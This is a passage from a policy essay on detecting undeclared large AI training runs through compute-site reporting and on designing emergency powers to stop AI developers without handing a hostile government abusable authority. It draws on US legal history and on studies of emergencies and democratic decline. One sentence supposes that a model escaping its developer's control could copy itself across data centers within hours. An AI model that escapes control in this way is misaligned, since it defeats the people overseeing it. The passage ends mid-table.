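Suppose the regulator wants to find any run of 10^26 operations that its developer has not declared. Each site above the threshold could report six things every quarter:

1. the site's location
2. its operator
3. its total computing capacity
4. the electricity it used
5. a code for each customer that used more than 10^25 operations over the past year in jobs linking thousands of chips, with the total
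6. the number of that customer's declared training run, or a blank

An inspector looks for codes whose totals add up to more than 10^26 and whose last field is blank. The regulator waits for such a match before asking a judge to order the provider to reveal the name. The reporting level is lower, at 10^25, because a customer could split the work among providers. To stay below that level everywhere, the customer would have to use more than ten providers, which would make training slower and more expensive.

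A registry can add up one customer's use at several providers only if they all use the same code for that customer. An independent body could generate the code from the parent company's registration number with a secret key. Without the key, officials could identify customers by running every registered company's number through the formula and matching the results. The body that holds the key must also be hard to capture, which raises the problem of independence again, though for a much smaller office.

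The electricity figure is a check on operators who train their own models and might lie. A run on 29,000 H100s uses about 40 megawatts, including cooling, so a site that draws that much and reports very little work should be inspected. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use, as Ansari points out, and nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Serving a popular model to millions of users also takes enormous computing power, so the fifth field counts only jobs that link thousands of chips, which is typical of training and less common in serving. This test would become weaker if developers learned to train across loosely connected groups of chips.

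This record leaves out small customers, individual users, the purpose of the work, and any details of the data or model. It also leaves out serial numbers, which manufacturers can keep for tracing smuggled chips. At early 2024 prices, the reporting level of 10^25 operations cost at least $10 million, so a newspaper that spent $10,000 searching leaked documents would be at least a thousand times below it. A hostile government that inherited the registry would have a list of large buildings and a few coded totals. To find the newspaper, it would have to go to the cloud companies, as it could have done without the registry.

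## Deciding whether to create emergency powers in advance

Once officials know which developer to stop, they need a legal power to stop it, and in a crisis they would want to use that power within hours. Legislators can create the power now, while they have time to limit it, or wait until officials need it. If they create it now, a hostile government may be able to use it.

### The loaded-weapon argument

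Opponents of advance powers often compare them to a loaded weapon, an image from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 1942 the Army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave much of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in California, and a court convicted him for it. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the conviction. Jackson wrote that an unconstitutional military order is a passing incident that the next commander can revoke, but that a court that approves the order creates a lasting principle, which "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need.

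Applied to emergency powers over AI, the argument makes three claims:

1. Officials who hold an emergency power will find reasons to use it.
2. Each use becomes a precedent for a wider one.
3. A later government can use the power without asking for anyone's consent again.

Jackson had seen a narrow ruling used to justify a broader power. In 1943 he joined *Hirabayashi v. United States*, which upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans. The chief justice wrote three times in the opinion that the Court was deciding only about the curfew. A year later, the majority cited the ruling as a reason to uphold the expulsion of Japanese Americans.

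This history is weaker evidence against advance powers than it looks. The Army improvised its orders during wartime, and Jackson objected that judges had approved them. Judges could also approve an improvised order against an AI company, so Congress would not prevent a bad precedent by not passing a statute in advance. Bradley (2013) describes the general worry as letting government authority grow in a perceived emergency, whatever the legal source of that authority.

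The evidence that officials will find reasons to use a power is mixed. Justice Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case, that the framers of the American constitution may have suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His example was Germany's Weimar Constitution, which let the president suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement. German governments across the political spectrum used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights permanently.

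On the other hand, Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act in 1950, which let the president lock up suspected spies and saboteurs in an internal security emergency. The law was in force during the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and most of the Vietnam War, but no president used it, and Congress repealed it in 1971.

The claim about consent applies most directly to statutes. Three days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law with no expiry date authorizing force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. In 2014, President Obama relied on that law, without new authorization from Congress, to bomb the Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had by then disowned. A president who inherited an AI emergency statute could similarly apply it to developers and models that lawmakers had never heard of when they passed it.

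### Replies to the argument

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) question whether emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never shrinking back. They ask what mechanism would produce a ratchet and whether the result would be bad. They also defend the view that constitutional limits should loosen in an emergency so that the executive can act forcefully, and that judges should generally defer to the executive.

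American history gives them some support. Congress repealed the detention law after 21 years, and the Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* after 74, calling it "gravely wrong" in 2018. But both corrections took much longer than the few years for which a hostile government would need the power.

A more practical reply is that powers improvised in a crisis may be broader than powers written in advance. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) quotes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's warning of a downward cycle in which politicians answer each terrorist attack with harsher laws, and the next attack creates demand for more. Ackerman wanted countries to break the cycle by agreeing on limited emergency rules beforehand.

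But legislators do not always give a president everything he asks for. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies but says political opposition is one of the forces that limit how much they gain. In September 2001, the White House asked for authority to use force against any future terrorism, and Congress refused that part of the request even in the three days after the attacks.

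Advance limits also fail if officials can choose a looser law. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. But ministers imposed the Covid lockdown under a 1984 public health law that had weaker controls. An AI emergency statute would therefore need to replace the other legal routes, or a president could avoid its safeguards by continuing to use export letters and the Defense Production Act.

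Another reply is that those existing routes already give a hostile government enough power, so one more statute would add little. This may be true, but it also weakens the case for the statute, since a well-meaning government has the same export letters and the same Defense Production Act. The two governments would differ in how far they would stretch the law. An honest official may hesitate to stop a dangerous model when the legal basis is doubtful, while a hostile one would go ahead and let the company sue. If that difference is large, a clear statute helps the honest official more than the hostile one.

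The most AI-specific argument for creating emergency powers in advance is speed. A model that had escaped its developer's control could copy itself to other data centers within hours, faster than Congress can draft a law. Writers who favour central control think the risk of catastrophe makes such powers essential. Some critics of worldwide chip controls answer that a permanent dictatorship could be worse than human extinction.

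Claims of urgency still need checking. The Army said in 1942 that it had no time to hold loyalty hearings. Justice Frank Murphy, who also dissented in *Korematsu*, pointed out that the Army took nearly four months after Pearl Harbor to issue the first exclusion order and almost eleven to remove the last person. Britain had individually examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months. An AI statute could require officials to state how soon they expect the harm, so that a judge or legislator can compare the forecast with how quickly they then act.

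### Acting outside the law and asking afterwards

Gross proposes a way to handle emergencies without creating any powers in advance. In his model of extra-legal measures, officials may break the law if they believe nothing else can prevent a disaster, but they must openly admit what they did. The public then decides, through legislators, courts or voters, whether to approve, excuse or punish the act. Gross argues that because officials can't be sure of this verdict, they will break the law only when the need is great. The act also leaves the law unchanged, which limits its value as a precedent. Jackson took a similar position in *Korematsu*. He would not have interfered with the Army, but he refused to let civilian courts enforce its orders.

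Abraham Lincoln came close to following this model. He suspended the right to challenge detention in court in April 1861, defended the decision to Congress in July, and received its authorization in March 1863. Under the same model, an official with no legal authority to order an AI data center to shut down would have to persuade the operator to obey and then ask Congress for protection from prosecution.

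The model depends on an honest verdict afterwards, which a hostile government can often prevent. A government whose party controls the legislature can approve its own conduct, and an American president can pardon subordinates who broke federal law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The uncertainty meant to deter officials would then mostly affect civil servants and companies, who might refuse to help in a real emergency for fear of being blamed later.

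### Evidence on emergencies and democratic decline

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that those under a state of emergency were 59 percent more likely to decline. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raises the figure to 75 percent.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes how the two researchers used V-Dem's expert ratings to find 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They combined these with two sources on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious democratic decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

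A 75 percent increase in risk may be small in absolute terms. If a democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5 percent.

The figures also do not show that emergencies cause decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan, and a coup attempt can lead to both an emergency and a decline. The V-Dem experts may also lower a country's rating partly because its government has declared an emergency, which would account for some of the correlation.

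Whether emergency powers harm democracy seems to depend on the reason for the emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused, but not to those declared over natural disasters. Political turmoil or the leader's motives probably account for much of the decline, since emergency powers alone should do the same damage after a flood or an earthquake. An AI emergency would usually resemble the domestic events, because people build the models and outsiders would have trouble checking what the government said about the danger.

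Case studies can show more of the process. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* follows South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, and concludes that emergencies sped up democratic decline. Turkey's government used its 2016–2018 emergency to carry out mass purges, close media outlets and move to a presidential system. But the institute chose only countries whose democracies had declined, and it acknowledges that many others have come through emergencies unharmed.

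### Evidence on having the powers at all

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared the emergency rules in national constitutions. They score who can declare an emergency, who must approve it, what events justify it, and which extra powers the government then gets. This addresses whether to create emergency powers more directly than comparing countries during emergencies with countries in normal times, which does not settle the question.

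*Why do governments call a state of emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) only partly supports Jackson's remark that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. It found that countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. Where the rules make it easier to declare an emergency, governments declare more of them over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. The first result is a simple comparison, and the countries without such rules may differ in many other ways. Most of them also have emergency statutes, so they are a poor model for a government with no emergency powers.

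Natural disasters allow a somewhat cleaner test of whether the powers work, because no government can cause an earthquake. Data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 show that, among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the pattern. Human rights also suffered more in the larger disasters. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which suggests that something else about these countries, such as poor administration, may explain the deaths.

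*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of terrorism in 79 countries, found that declaring an emergency generally led to substantially more repression. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This casts some doubt on whether emergencies stop terrorism, though governments also tend to keep them in force where they expect more attacks.

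None of this work can establish causation as an experiment could, and none of it concerns AI. It gives drafters more reason to worry about long lists of extra powers than about having an emergency law at all. It also provides little evidence that giving the executive more power improves the emergency response.

### Working out the break-even point

Governments can make this decision by comparing the expected gains and losses from creating the powers over the next twenty years. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI emergency in that time, and that having powers ready would reduce the losses from it by 50 units compared with improvising. The expected gain is 0.10 × 50, or 5 units.

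Suppose also that the chance of a hostile government is 9.5 percent, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.5 percent over 20 years, and that such a government would misuse the powers half the time. The chance of misuse is then 0.095 × 0.5, or 4.75 percent. Creating the powers is worthwhile only if the marginal harm of a misuse is below the expected benefit of 5 units divided by 0.0475. That is about 105 units, or roughly twice what the powers would save in one emergency.

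The next table changes one input at a time and shows how the limit moves.

| Input | Starting value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI emergency | 10% | 2%: limit of 21 units | 30%: limit of 316 |
| Loss that advance powers would save | 50 units | 5 units: limit of 11 | 200 units: limit of 421 |
| Chance of a hostile government | 9.5% | 2%: limit of 500 | 40%: limit of 25 |
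| Chance that it misuses the powers | 50% | 10%: limit of 526 | 90%: limit of 58 |

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles or halves the limit, so the inputs people are least certain about matter most. The chance of misuse matters least, because even extreme estimates of it change the limit only ninefold, whereas estimates of the loss saved change it fortyfold. Someone who thinks officials could do almost as well with an export letter will put the loss saved near 5, while someone who expects a model to spread within hours may put it at 200 or more.

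The marginal harm is at least as uncertain, and it depends on the kind of hostile government. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a government that abuses some powers, and that its misuse would add 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.40 × 0.5 × 10, or 2 units, which leaves 3 of the original 5. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a dictatorship, the powers are worth creating only if its misuse would add less than 300 units. Someone who thinks the powers could make a dictatorship permanent will put the harm far above that, and no realistic change in the other inputs would then make the powers worth creating.

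This calculation assumes that the powers do not make a hostile government more likely. If Lührmann and Rooney's 75 percent increase were entirely causal and applied to that risk, one year under an AI emergency would raise the yearly risk from 0.5 to about 0.9 percent. The extra 0.4 percentage points apply to all the harm a hostile government would do, including through police and tax inspectors. If that harm came to 500 units, the emergency year would add about 2 units of expected harm. Few people would reject the powers on that basis alone, but a five-year emergency would add about 9 units.

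### Options between building and waiting

A government can build the technical capacity to respond without giving anyone new legal authority. It could pay for experts who can examine a dangerous model, keep a tested list of contacts at cloud companies, and rehearse a shutdown with operators who volunteer. In an emergency, most companies would probably cooperate with a request backed by good evidence.

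Building capacity without legal authority is also risky, because a hostile government could add the authority with one order, as Turkey's did when it gave its deposit insurance fund hundreds of companies to run. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism might weaken a democracy more through the growth of the security apparatus and damage to democratic politics than through emergency powers. It is safer to build skills for finding and repairing faults, which are of little use against an opponent, and to leave the shutdown procedures with the companies.

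Legislators can also draft the law and leave it unenacted. British officials had prepared a bill for an influenza outbreak, and the government used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which passed in six days. Having a draft saves most of the time needed to write a law. Suppose an AI emergency does 5 units of damage a day and improvising a response would take ten days, which gives the 50 units above. If Congress could pass a prepared bill in three days, enacting it in advance would prevent only 15 units of damage. The expected gain from enacting it would fall from 5 to 1.5, and the limit on marginal harm from 105 to about 32.

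The British example also shows that preparing a law in advance does not ensure that prosecutors apply it correctly or that legislators have time to study it. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. Members of Parliament had little time to study the bill, which was more than 300 pages long. A draft AI law should therefore be public, and committees with members from both parties should examine it every year or two. American presidents have kept secret draft orders for emergencies since the 1950s, and people outside the government cannot object to these orders because they have not seen them. Even if a draft is public, officials may be tempted to add new powers to it in a crisis, when few legislators want to vote no.

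The remaining option is to enact the law but let only the legislature activate it. Jackson preferred this arrangement. He contrasted Weimar Germany with France, where only parliament could grant a "state of siege" and parliament could end it, and concluded that free government can survive emergency powers only if someone other than the executive controls them. Few countries follow that advice. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that the share of countries that give the legislature responsibility for declaring an emergency rose from about 4 percent in 1979 to 10 percent in 2010. Among constitutions with emergency rules, 81 percent let the head of state declare an emergency.

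If the powers are enacted in advance but need a legislative vote to activate, the text is settled before the crisis and legislators vote only on whether to use it. Unlike with an unenacted draft, agencies can write procedures and companies can prepare to follow them. The powers also stay inactive if legislators do nothing, and a president needs a majority to start using them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by contrast, an American president declares the emergency himself and can continue it with the support of only a third of one chamber, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both to override his veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

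Under Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", a simple majority could approve the first two months of an emergency, but each renewal would need a larger majority, rising from 60 percent to 80 percent. A minority could therefore soon end the emergency by voting against renewal.

Congress may be too slow to respond to a model that spreads in hours, and its members may be away from Washington. A statute could let officials stop a named system for three days while both chambers meet, and guarantee a vote that no senator can delay. A hostile president could still use those three days against a newspaper just before an election, so the law should also forbid a second order on the same grounds.

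Some governments would ignore the requirement to hold a vote. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule gives a government more ways to break it. An American president who skipped the vote would at least be acting against the will of Congress, which is when a president's legal position is weakest.

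A legislative vote offers no protection if the hostile government controls the legislature. Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency rules and used ordinary legislation to create a separate "state of emergency due to migration". From 2015, it governed under one emergency after another, often using powers unrelated to the crisis it had named.

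## Writing legal limits that survive a change of government

A legislature can repeal any limit an earlier legislature set by ordinary statute. Drafting cannot prevent this, but it can force a hostile government to hold a public vote first, or to win over someone it does not control.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a majority in either chamber can end the power by refusing to vote for renewal.

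The Defense Production Act's sunset removed some drastic powers early on. When Congress renewed the Act in 1953, it let the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The Korean War was almost over, and President Truman had recently seized the steel mills. A president who wanted to requisition an AI company's servers today would need authority from another law.

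Congress has treated the remaining titles more casually. Some renewals did little more than move the expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). September's extension was a single sentence in a stopgap spending bill, and the Congressional Record lists it among extensions for grain inspection, passport fees and cybersecurity information sharing. A member who objected to the Defense Production Act would have had to vote against funding the government. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, before Congress restored it.

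Section 215 of the Patriot Act is a better example of a sunset working, though it took almost two decades. In 2001 Congress let the FBI ask a secret court to make any business hand over records relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation. The power was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. From 2006 the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal in 2015, its critics let it lapse for a day, and Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal that spring but never agreed on one, and President Trump threatened a veto.

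The critics could not use the early renewal dates because they did not know what the government was doing. A sunset clause for AI powers should therefore require a public report on every use of them, due several months before the renewal vote.

Some powers can also be used after they expire. The lapse of section 215 did not affect investigations that were already open. During the Defense Production Act's 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not award new priority contracts but could arguably place new priority orders under existing ones. A hostile government that expected to lose a power could sign broad contracts or open many investigations beforehand. The statute should end every order issued under a power on the day that power expires, while still requiring the government to pay what it already owes.

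Drafters can also set a power to expire soon after an election. If the power to stop models expired on March 31 after each presidential election, a new president would have to ask a newly elected Congress to renew it within ten weeks of taking office. A president whose party controlled both chambers would probably succeed, unless the Senate still required 60 votes to end debate and the minority used that rule to block renewal. A dangerous model might appear while the power had lapsed. Congress could reduce this risk by making the testing staff permanent and applying the sunset only to powers to stop or restrict models.

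### Votes to continue a power and votes to end it

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Senate investigators had found four still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Originally, Congress could also end one at any time by a resolution that the president could not veto.

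The Supreme Court made that last provision unusable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him stay. The House of Representatives alone voted to reverse that decision, as immigration law then allowed. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply, which gave the president the veto that Trump used in 2019.

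Presidents usually renew emergencies each year by issuing a short notice. More than 40 were in force in 2025, including one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The Act requires both chambers to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither passed a resolution to end one until 2019. That year the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency at the Mexican border. The President vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto.

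Requiring Congress to approve the continuation of an emergency would shift the burden of winning votes from the president's opponents to the president. Suppose an emergency lapsed after 30 days unless both chambers passed a resolution extending it and the president signed the resolution. This would satisfy *Chadha*, because Congress would be making law in the ordinary way. With every member voting, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Under the approval rule, 218 representatives could end it by voting no, which is fewer than the 245 who opposed the border emergency. A majority leader could also end it by not scheduling a vote.

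A president could try to avoid the approval rule by declaring a new emergency on the day the old one lapsed. The statute should treat any declaration about the same model, developer or danger within a year as a continuation of the first. It should also require a separate vote on each emergency, or leaders could put a dozen extensions in one spending bill, as they did with the Defense Production Act.

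### Ackerman's rising majorities

The table applies Bruce Ackerman's escalator to Congress, assuming that the executive may act alone for the first week and that each approval lasts 60 days.

| Days of the emergency | Share needed | House, of 435 | Senate, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | No vote | – | – |
| 8–67 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| 68–127 | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 128–187 | 70% | 305 | 70 |
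| Each further 60 days | 80% | 348 | 80 |

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can extend an emergency once and every later extension needs 60 percent.

Support for security powers tends to fall as the original shock fades. The House passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 with 84 percent of the votes cast, and in May 2011 it extended section 215 and two other powers with 62 percent. Ackerman's schedule would have ended those powers well before 2011, although the drop in support does not prove that the country no longer needed them.

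The rising thresholds would also limit a party with a large majority. Democrats won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November, including independents who sit with them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A party of that size could approve the first 60 days alone but would need votes from the other party for the next 60. Fidesz, with 68 percent of Hungary's parliament in 2010, could have continued an emergency for about four months before needing votes from other parties.

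But Fidesz could also have amended the constitution to remove the schedule. The US Congress could repeal a schedule in an ordinary statute by a simple majority in both chambers, provided the president signed the repeal and no filibuster stopped it.

The schedule can also end emergency powers while they are still justified. If a dangerous model were still spreading after six months, 21 senators could stop the response, perhaps to win a concession on something else. Congress could keep the threshold at 60 percent for an order against one named system and apply the higher thresholds only to powers that cover the whole industry.

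### Protected officials after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress tried to keep some regulators independent by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for cause, usually neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. President Trump challenged this arrangement in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which required independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review and follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law.

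The next month he dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters alleged no misconduct and described their service as "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The two remaining commissioners were Republicans.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority counted three of the commission's functions as executive power: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing in federal court. The majority held that the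 president must be able to remove at will the people who exercise such power.

The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of boards have similar protections that are now in doubt. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its "distinct historical tradition". In a separate case decided the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her lawsuit continues, according to Texas Standard. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the ruling was narrow and that the Court faulted the administration for dismissing her without first letting her argue her case.

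An AI regulator that granted licences or fined developers would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and a new agency would not have the Federal Reserve's history to justify an exception. The president could therefore remove its leaders at will, even if its statute restricted removal. The Court left open whether Congress can protect from removal lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency head, and members of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court. A drafter could protect a chief model tester or a licensing tribunal in the hope that the Court would accept it, but should not design the regime to depend on that protection.

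One advantage of the ruling is that a new president can dismiss a hostile predecessor's appointees on the first day. Poland's government could not do this with its broadcasting council after 2023. The majority also argued that voters can hold the president responsible for a regulator only if he controls it. That argument is weaker where the regulator's decisions are secret, since voters cannot judge decisions they do not know about.

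Congress still has several ways to protect a regulator's work:

- **Separate testing from licensing.** The Court left room for job protection in bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress could also put the testers in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and whom only Congress can remove. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), such an official cannot execute the law. Testers there could publish a finding that a banned model was safe, but they could not license it.
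- **Require more votes to stop a model.** On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require someone from the minority to agree. A president could dismiss the minority members, as happened at the FTC, but the board would then be unable to issue stop orders at all. The four-vote rule should not apply to approvals, or the same dismissals would block every new model.
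- **Tie the power to the protection.** In *Slaughter*, the FTC kept its powers and lost the independence that had been part of the original bargain. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto if it wanted to take such powers back. An AI statute could state that the licensing power ends if a court strikes down the limits on removal.

Making the licensing power depend on the removal limits would be risky, because after *Slaughter* a developer could sue to have those limits struck down and so abolish the power. Congress could instead make the licensing power depend on the four-vote rule, which has a better chance of surviving in court.

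Giving a decision to an official other than the president adds little protection if the president can dismiss that official. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how H.R. 7688 would transfer decisions about subsidies and purchases from the president to a member of an interagency committee. A president could still choose someone compliant for that role. The bill would also remove a check by letting large projects of this kind go ahead without an act of Congress.

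### Narrow triggers and published reasons

Procedural limits have a firmer legal basis than job protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for how agencies do their work.

H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April, would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and allow compulsory orders under it only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Although these conditions look narrower than "necessary or appropriate" to national defense, the president declares the first two himself and can dismiss the health secretary, who determines the third. Dozens of national emergencies are already in force, so a hostile president might not need to declare a new one unless the bill's final text required a link between the emergency and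 the order.

A better trigger for an AI statute is a test result that someone else can check. Officials could stop a named model only if two laboratories, at least one outside the executive branch, had found that it exceeded a published danger threshold. This would prevent officials from inventing the result by themselves. But developers might find dangers that no published test covers, so the statute would need a short exception, lasting perhaps a week, after which officials would have to publish a test.

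Published reasons help judges check whether officials used the power for its stated purpose. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the stated reason, enforcing voting rights, did not match the evidence of how officials reached the decision. The challengers won partly because they obtained internal emails, which a careful government would not leave behind.

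A stop order should list every model the office has tested for the same danger, with each model's results and what the office did about it, to make selective treatment harder to hide. The targeted developer could then see if a model from a company friendly to the government scored as badly and stayed on the market. The office could give numerical scores without explaining how to reproduce an attack, and put classified details in an annex for the judge and senior members of both parties in Congress. Officials might respond by not testing their friends' models, so the statute should require them to test every model above a set size within the same number of days.

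### Orders that expire unless a judge confirms them

Individual orders need their own deadlines, because a sunset date years away does little for a developer whose model is offline today. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a warrant in an emergency, but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let officials order a model offline for seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge had confirmed it.

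If an order to stop a developer's models expired after seven days unless a judge approved it, the government would have to go to court to keep the order in force. Under such a rule, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have lapsed after a week without a judge's approval. A hostile government could still issue a new order each week, so the statute should also cap the total time that officials can stop any developer's models without a judge's approval at, say, 14 days a year.

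Fast court review is of little use if the court cannot suspend the order while it hears the case. In 1942 Congress created a special court to hear challenges to wartime price controls, but did not let it or any other court suspend a price rule while a case was pending. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction two years later in *Yakus v. United States*, which involved a meat dealer convicted of selling beef above the legal price. A hostile majority in Congress could add a similar clause to an AI statute and still claim that every developer had access to a judge.

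An explicit power to suspend orders would make that change more visible. The statute should also say that a suspension stays in force during an appeal unless the government shows that the model is likely to cause serious physical harm or widespread damage before the appeal ends. Otherwise a higher court could put the judge's ruling on hold, as happened in the steel and tariff cases. A judge might let a truly dangerous model back online. Judges could reduce this risk by suspending only part of an order, for example by restoring a model for existing business customers while its cybersecurity functions remained off.

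The chief justice alone selects the members of the secret surveillance court, so one person's preferences can shape it for years. For AI cases, the courts could instead draw three judges by lot from all the federal appeals courts, with security clearance to see classified evidence. A lottery would make it hard for either side to find a favourable judge, although it would offer little protection once one political party has appointed most of the judges.

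### Letting users go to court

A developer may prefer not to sue a government that will judge its next model. The developer's customers have less to lose by suing, but they need standing (the right to bring a case), which requires them to show a concrete injury that the government caused and a court could remedy.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard this is when officials rely on informal pressure. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It found they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals. A newspaper left off a list of approved users would have the same problem if the developer said it had drawn up the list itself.

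A statute can make it easier for plaintiffs to prove the injury that the Constitution requires, though it cannot remove that requirement. It could require officials to log every request they make to a developer about who may use a model, and entitle excluded customers to see the entries about them. It could also treat a request to exclude a customer as a government decision that the customer can challenge, even if the developer agreed to it. Officials might then avoid the log by making requests by telephone. A penalty for unlogged requests would deter some of them, and developers should have to keep their own log so that an investigator could compare the two.

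Millions of people may use one model, and separate lawsuits from even a few of them could delay an urgent shutdown. Congress could limit the right to sue to customers who had a paid contract when the order took effect, and have the same judges hear their cases together. Journalists and political parties without a contract would need a separate right to challenge their exclusion from an approved list.

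### Dividing powers between federal and state governments

States can obstruct a hostile federal government because the president does not appoint their officials. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to carry out federal background checks on gun buyers. A federal AI regime that relied on state inspectors would therefore need the states' continued cooperation.

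The risk that a hostile government can stop a model depends heavily on whether the federal and state governments can each act alone or must agree. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of being hostile at a given time. If either can act alone, the chance that a hostile government holds the power is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If both must agree, the chance that both are hostile is 1 percent, though shared party loyalty would raise this, possibly to several percent. Requiring agreement also lets one hostile or badly informed governor block a justified shutdown. Giving a state the power to stop models would increase the risk of misuse unless that power also required federal agreement.

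The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave states a veto over sites for storing nuclear waste, unless both chambers of Congress voted to override the veto. Nevada vetoed Yucca Mountain in April 2002, and Congress overrode it within about three and a half months. Nevada's continued opposition still helped to stall the project, which has never opened.

A similar rule could require federal officials to get the governor's consent before closing a data center for more than a few days, though Congress could overrule a refusal. The rule would suit physical sites better than models, since a model may run in a dozen states at once. A hostile government could also bypass the governor by ordering the developer to switch off its software, so the rule would have to cover any order with the same effect. Congress could repeal the rule or override state law, as President Trump has proposed for state AI laws.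 States would then keep only their right under *Printz* to refuse to help.

### Which safeguards fail under one-party control

One party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for about 14 of the 46 years before January 2027, so a drafter should expect this to happen again while a permanent statute is in force. Courts are harder to classify because judges often rule against the party that appointed them. For example, three justices chosen by Republican presidents joined the decision against President Trump's tariffs. The last column below assumes the worst case, in which judges reliably support the government.

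| Safeguard | Whose cooperation it needs | One party holds the presidency and Congress | That party also controls the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
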